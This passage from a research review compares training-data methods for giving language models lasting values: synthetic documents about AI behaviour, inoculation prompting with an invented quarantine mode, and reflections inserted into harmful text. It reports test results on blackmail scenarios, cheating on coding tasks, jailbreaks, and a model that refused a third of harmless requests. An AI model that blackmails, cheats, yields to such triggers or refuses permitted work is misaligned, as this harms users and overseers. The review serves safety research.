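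### Two laboratories, two results

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested whether training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI still affects a model after reinforcement learning. Both used much larger models than Tice or the animal researchers did. The effect mostly faded in OpenAI's experiment, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it lasted.

OpenAI used a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained the good-behaviour and bad-behaviour versions on 230,000 of Tice's documents each. Both versions and the baseline then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. All three ended up about equally capable, so differences in ability don't complicate the comparison.

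On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in Tice's study. They were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less closely related to the documents. The researchers also ran seven chat tests. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human welfare. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks with tools, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat.

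Reinforcement learning had more influence on the chat tests. Scores on all of them except blackmail improved as training went on, even though it contained nothing about safety. A developer who looked only at the final score of the model with good documents could easily credit the documents with this improvement.

Kutasov's team prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One had only supervised fine-tuning, mostly on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Another was trained on documents about Claude's constitution before the same fine-tuning. The other two were trained on those documents and then on conversations that showed either harmless behaviour or good answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. The advantage from the documents and the good conversations lasted throughout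 the reinforcement learning, both in the blackmail scenarios and in a broader automated audit. The version trained without this material also improved, but the researchers judged the final models trained with it to be qualitatively better.

The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Effects mostly faded (OpenAI's model) | Effects lasted (Anthropic's model) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | About 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios involving various AI systems | A varied collection about Claude and its constitution, plus stories; the largest version exceeded 300 million tokens |
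| Fine-tuning after the documents | Reasoning, mathematics and coding | General chat and tool use, with added conversations about good behaviour in two versions |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Tasks that target harmlessness |
| Comparison models | No documents, and documents about bad behaviour | The same general fine-tuning without documents |
| Tests | Multiple choice, chat and tasks with tools | Fictional dilemmas, questions about the constitution and an automated audit |

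The reinforcement learning is a likelier explanation than the amount of text, which was similar for both teams. Anthropic's tasks rewarded behaviour close to what the documents described, so they could keep strengthening it, while OpenAI's tasks did nothing to reinforce it. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a value survives neutral training. Kutasov and colleagues show that a value can last when later training supports it.

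The content of the documents may also matter. Anthropic's corpus described the character the model would later play and explained its principles, while Tice's documents were about assorted fictional systems. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants raised compassion more than documents that didn't mention AI. A model could learn that AI systems in stories behave well without applying this to its own work on a coding problem.

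The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat its bad ones, and it was also one of Anthropic's main measures. If Kutasov's team had relied on tests of cheating in coding tasks, they might have found a smaller effect.

It is also unclear how much of the effect in OpenAI's experiment faded, because a value that never carried over from stories to coding tasks would look the same at the end as one that carried over and then disappeared. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run the same realistic tests on the models just before and after reasoning training. They could then swap the later training, giving a model trained on Anthropic's documents only mathematics and coding, and a model trained on Tice's documents harmlessness tasks. If the kind of later training explains the difference, the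 results should swap too.

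## Including contrary material with an answer instead of withholding it

Developers can't stop users or later training from challenging a value, but they can prepare a model for the challenge. A developer could leave the case for profit in the ship dispatcher's corpus and add a reply, or mark it as belonging to a setting where different standards apply. Psychologists tested a similar idea on people long before language models existed.

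### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) studied beliefs so widely shared that students had probably seldom heard anyone dispute them. Students who first read weakened objections, each with a refutation, kept more of their belief when it was later attacked than students who had read only supporting arguments.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied 168 psychology students and added a harder test. The four beliefs concerned health, for instance that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive message gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational message gave two objections, such as that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and answered them. The attack developed two objections at length, either the ones the student had already seen answered or new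 ones. Afterwards, students rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15.

| Read before the attack | Belief without an attack | After an attack using the answered objections | After an attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Support and refutation | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

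Support alone produced the strongest belief before the attack but gave little protection. Refutation alone protected well against the objections it had answered but not at all against new ones. McGuire cites other studies in which it gave some protection against new objections too. Only support and refutation together clearly helped against both kinds. Someone who measured belief only before the attack would have chosen support alone, which was one of the worst preparations.

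McGuire's explanation was that people avoid objections to beliefs they consider obvious, so they become confident in those beliefs but unpractised at defending them, much as someone raised in a germ-free environment has little resistance to a virus. The brittleness prediction is the same idea applied to AI models.

McGuire's result may not carry over to language models. In his account, reading an objection shows students that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to take the supporting reasons seriously. Nothing similar happens when a model is trained to predict a document. A model pretrained on the web has also been trained on objections to nearly everything, so it hasn't been shielded from opposing arguments. And the experiment took a single two-hour session, so it doesn't show that the protection lasts even in people.

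### Leaving toxic text in pretraining

The simplest alternative to filtering is to keep the bad text and correct the model afterwards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pretrained on corpora containing 0% to 20% toxic text. Without correction, the models' writing became more toxic as the share of toxic text in training increased.

The researchers then tried to correct the models with prompts and with steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction as it generates text. Both methods worked better on models pretrained on 10% toxic text than on models pretrained on clean text. Pretraining on the 10% toxic text and then applying weak steering reduced toxicity more than any baseline and did the least damage to the model's ability to predict text.

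A plausible explanation is that a model has to read a fair amount of toxic text before it represents toxicity distinctly, and steering works only on something the model represents. If so, filtering out that text can make later correction harder. But the result is about how easily developers can correct a model, not how long the correction lasts. And a developer who kept the toxic text but skipped the correction would have a worse model than one who had filtered.

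### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep a harmful subject in the training data but rewrite the text about it. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers started with dialogues based on harmful web content, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and offers something constructive. They then used a small Llama model to turn the dialogues into educational articles. The researchers argue that only excluding harmful content leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, whereas the articles explain what is wrong with that content.

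The resulting models, called SafeLM, also had filtered data, training in refusals and special tags on harmful text, so nobody can credit their behaviour to the rewriting alone. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared SafeLM with their own small models. SafeLM was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests. Their own models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but more jailbreaks succeeded. Some of its safety apparently came from refusing too much. (SafeLM had also trained on ten times as much text.)

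In a preliminary report on the same project, Minder, Jiao and colleagues noticed that SafeLM was weakest against harmful requests disguised as educational material. They suspect that rewriting harmful text as educational material created this weakness. Similarly, a dispatcher trained on arguments for profit only in the form of business-school case studies might be easiest to persuade with a case study.

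### Pairing harmful text with a moral comment

Minder's team kept the original text of the harmful documents and inserted a short reflection into each. A safety classifier scored about 500 million web documents, and the team selected all those rated harmful, which made up 5.5% of the text. They added an equal amount of harmless text so that the model wouldn't associate moral reasoning only with harm. A language model then read each document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it, citing articles of a written constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text.

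A marker before each reflection shows that the speaker has changed. The same marker introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. The model is meant to learn about the world from the document and about the assistant's values from the reflection.

The researchers pretrained four models, each with 3 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. One model had reflections throughout pretraining, another had them only in midtraining, and a third had none. The fourth also had no reflections, and the harmful documents were filtered out of its training data. All four then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model without reflections, and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among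 16 values, while the models with late reflections or none favoured learning and creativity.

At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the same gaps were only about 2 and 4 points. Minder's team take this as a sign that the method improves with scale. They may be right, but the evidence is limited to two scales and a single random seed.

One of the smaller experiments tested whether keeping the harmful text in the training data helped. The team trained a model on the reflections alone and showed it the surrounding harmful documents only as context. This model did about as well on questions about the constitution as a model with no reflections, and it was only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. So reflections seem to work best when the model also learns the text they discuss. In the preliminary report, filtering alone didn't improve resistance to jailbreaks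 and sometimes slightly reduced it.

The method's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies were in the same reflective style as the comments. With ordinary replies, the assistant apparently drew on some other character the model had learned. But values from pretraining could also appear without supporting examples in post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, the model with reflections throughout still cited that article, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did.

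### Tying bad conduct to a marked setting

Sometimes the contrary material is mixed with data the developer needs. Suppose the only records that teach the dispatcher how to fill in the company's forms were written by clerks who always sent the cheapest crew. Inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced in 2025, lets the developer train on such records. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You care only about profit", during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

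The reasoning follows from the fine-tuning loss for a reply y to a request x, which is −log π(y | s, x) when there is a system prompt s. If the prompt already makes the profit-seeking reply likely, the loss starts low and training puts little pressure on the model's general tendencies. The model still learns the forms, because the prompt doesn't make those likely. This also suggests why a meaningless tag doesn't work, since it doesn't make any reply more likely.

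In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give an invented word the necessary meaning beforehand. The word named a quarantine mode, and they midtrained an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens about AI systems that misbehave only in that mode. In one document, an assistant in quarantine mode tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the assistant would have recommended emergency care outside the mode.

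The team then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations that gave dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, using a system prompt that put the model in quarantine mode. They tested it without the new word, first with an ordinary prompt and then with prompts that mentioned a similar mode in plain English.

| Model | Prompt in the test | Dangerous advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
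| No special midtraining | Ordinary | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine midtraining | Ordinary | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine midtraining | "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine midtraining | "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine midtraining | "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With an ordinary prompt, midtraining more than halved both kinds of bad behaviour. Harmless features of the training data, such as replying in German, still carried over to other conversations. But a user could bring back much of the bad behaviour by mentioning a sandbox. None of these prompts had that effect before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice.

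Ordinary inoculation prompting led to a smaller amount of dangerous advice than the midtraining did, and to about as much of the other misbehaviour. The midtraining also didn't work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights. Documents about a mode in which the assistant relates everything to baking also reduced misbehaviour, though by less, so some of the midtraining's benefit didn't depend on the subject of the documents.

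*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes a way to make the marked setting harder to reach. The developer first teaches the model a new word for the bad trait, changing only the numbers that represent that word. The word is then the entire system prompt during fine-tuning. Before release, the developer deletes it from the model's vocabulary so that no user can enter it. That might not be enough, because ordinary English words brought the behaviour back in O'Brien's experiment.

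### When the model learns the claim but not the warning

The main danger of including contrary material is that the model learns the material and ignores the label marking it as wrong. Mayne and colleagues (2026) call this negation neglect. O'Brien and colleagues describe the finding as a difficulty in learning negated and conditional statements from documents, which extends to behaviour that matters for safety.

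Take a document with a label l, a contrary claim c and an answer a. Training on all but the label minimises

loss = −log π(c | l) − log π(a | l, c)

The first term rewards the model for producing the claim after the label. The formula doesn't cover cases where the label is absent, so the model's behaviour there depends on how the training generalises. The developer could drop the first term and train only on the answer, but Minder's small model lost most of the benefit that way.

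O'Brien's team may have seen negation neglect when they varied the amount of quarantine text. Ten million tokens had very little effect. Misbehaviour was lowest at 300 million tokens, with 26% dangerous advice in this set of runs, and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. They suggest that with so much text, the examples of misbehaviour affected the model more than the condition attached to them, but they haven't tested this explanation.

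Slocum and colleagues tested labels directly, though on factual beliefs rather than values. They began every synthetic document with a warning that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make the model believe something false. A second version also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. Attributing a document to an invented country called "Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

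Slocum's team did prevent the false beliefs by training the model on conversations with a system prompt that labeled the facts false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When that prompt was absent, the model didn't believe them. A similar instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but didn't reliably prevent it. They think the model tied the false material to the role it was given in the conversation, so its ordinary beliefs didn't change.

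That would also explain some of the other results. An inoculation prompt gives the model a role in which the bad behaviour makes sense. Minder's reflections assign the harmful text to one speaker and the objection to another, and they worked much less well when written in the third person. A developer who wants the dispatcher to know the case for profit should therefore have another character make it and have the assistant reply. If the argument is instead prefaced with a note that it is mistaken, the model might just learn the argument.

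### How the two approaches compare

| | Withholding | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small for a filter that looks for a topic, higher for one that must judge which side a text takes | Someone must write or generate a good answer to each document, 51.4 million in Minder's main experiment |
| Leakage | Documents the filter missed, facts the model infers, and text that users paste in | The model may ignore the label, or a similar prompt may bring the behaviour back |
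| Knowledge of the opposing case | Weak until someone supplies it | Good enough to recognise and discuss the case |
| Behaviour under challenge | Strong resistance to relearning technical knowledge, but little sign of protection for values | Some advantage on values survives further training, while resistance to jailbreaks does not |

No study seems to have directly compared whether values last longer when contrary material is included with an answer or withheld. Minder's team came closest when they trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models, including the filtered one, got worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those trained on reflections from the start still did best. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, and on one test the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original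 safety examples largely prevented the damage, whether or not the model had trained on reflections.

A model can stay ahead while losing much of its advantage, so this doesn't establish that values persist better when contrary material is included with an answer. Chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored the models. The filtered model's training data lacked the reflections as well as the harmful text, so its lower score could be due entirely to training on less text about the constitution.

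A better experiment would give both models the same number of comments in favour of the value. In one corpus, half the comments would answer contrary documents. In the other, the developer would replace those documents with neutral ones and attach the comments to them. Each model would need a control trained without the comments. The researchers could then use McGuire's design and challenge every model with both arguments answered in the first corpus and arguments that appeared in neither. If including answers only teaches a model to reply to particular objections, the advantage of including them should disappear on the new arguments.

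### What to withhold and what to answer

Until someone runs that experiment, whether to withhold material should depend mainly on why it is harmful. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in the hands of anyone who can use them, whatever the model's values. The argument for cheap crews is harmful only if it changes what the dispatcher does. Users will also raise it eventually, so withholding it gains little.

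Facts need separate treatment. If small ports close as often under fair allocation as without it, a developer who hides the records or adds a clever rebuttal to them is protecting a false belief. The developer should leave the records in and give the dispatcher reasons for fairness that don't depend on keeping small ports open.

| Contrary material | What to do | Result that would show the choice was wrong |
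|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for serious harm | Withhold | The model answers detailed questions anyway, or brief fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
| Common arguments against the value | Have another speaker make them and the assistant reply, and include positive reasons for the value | The model gives way more often than a copy that never read the arguments, or starts making them unprompted |
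| True facts that undermine a supporting belief | Include them without a rebuttal | The model denies the facts when shown reliable records |
| False claims | Withhold, or confine them to conversations in which the assistant is told to pretend | The model repeats the claims in ordinary conversation |
| Opposing examples mixed with useful data | Separate them if possible, otherwise use an inoculation prompt | A prompt that resembles the training prompt brings the behaviour back |
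| Opposing examples with no other use | Withhold, most strictly in the later stages | A copy trained with the examples behaves just as well after the same challenge |
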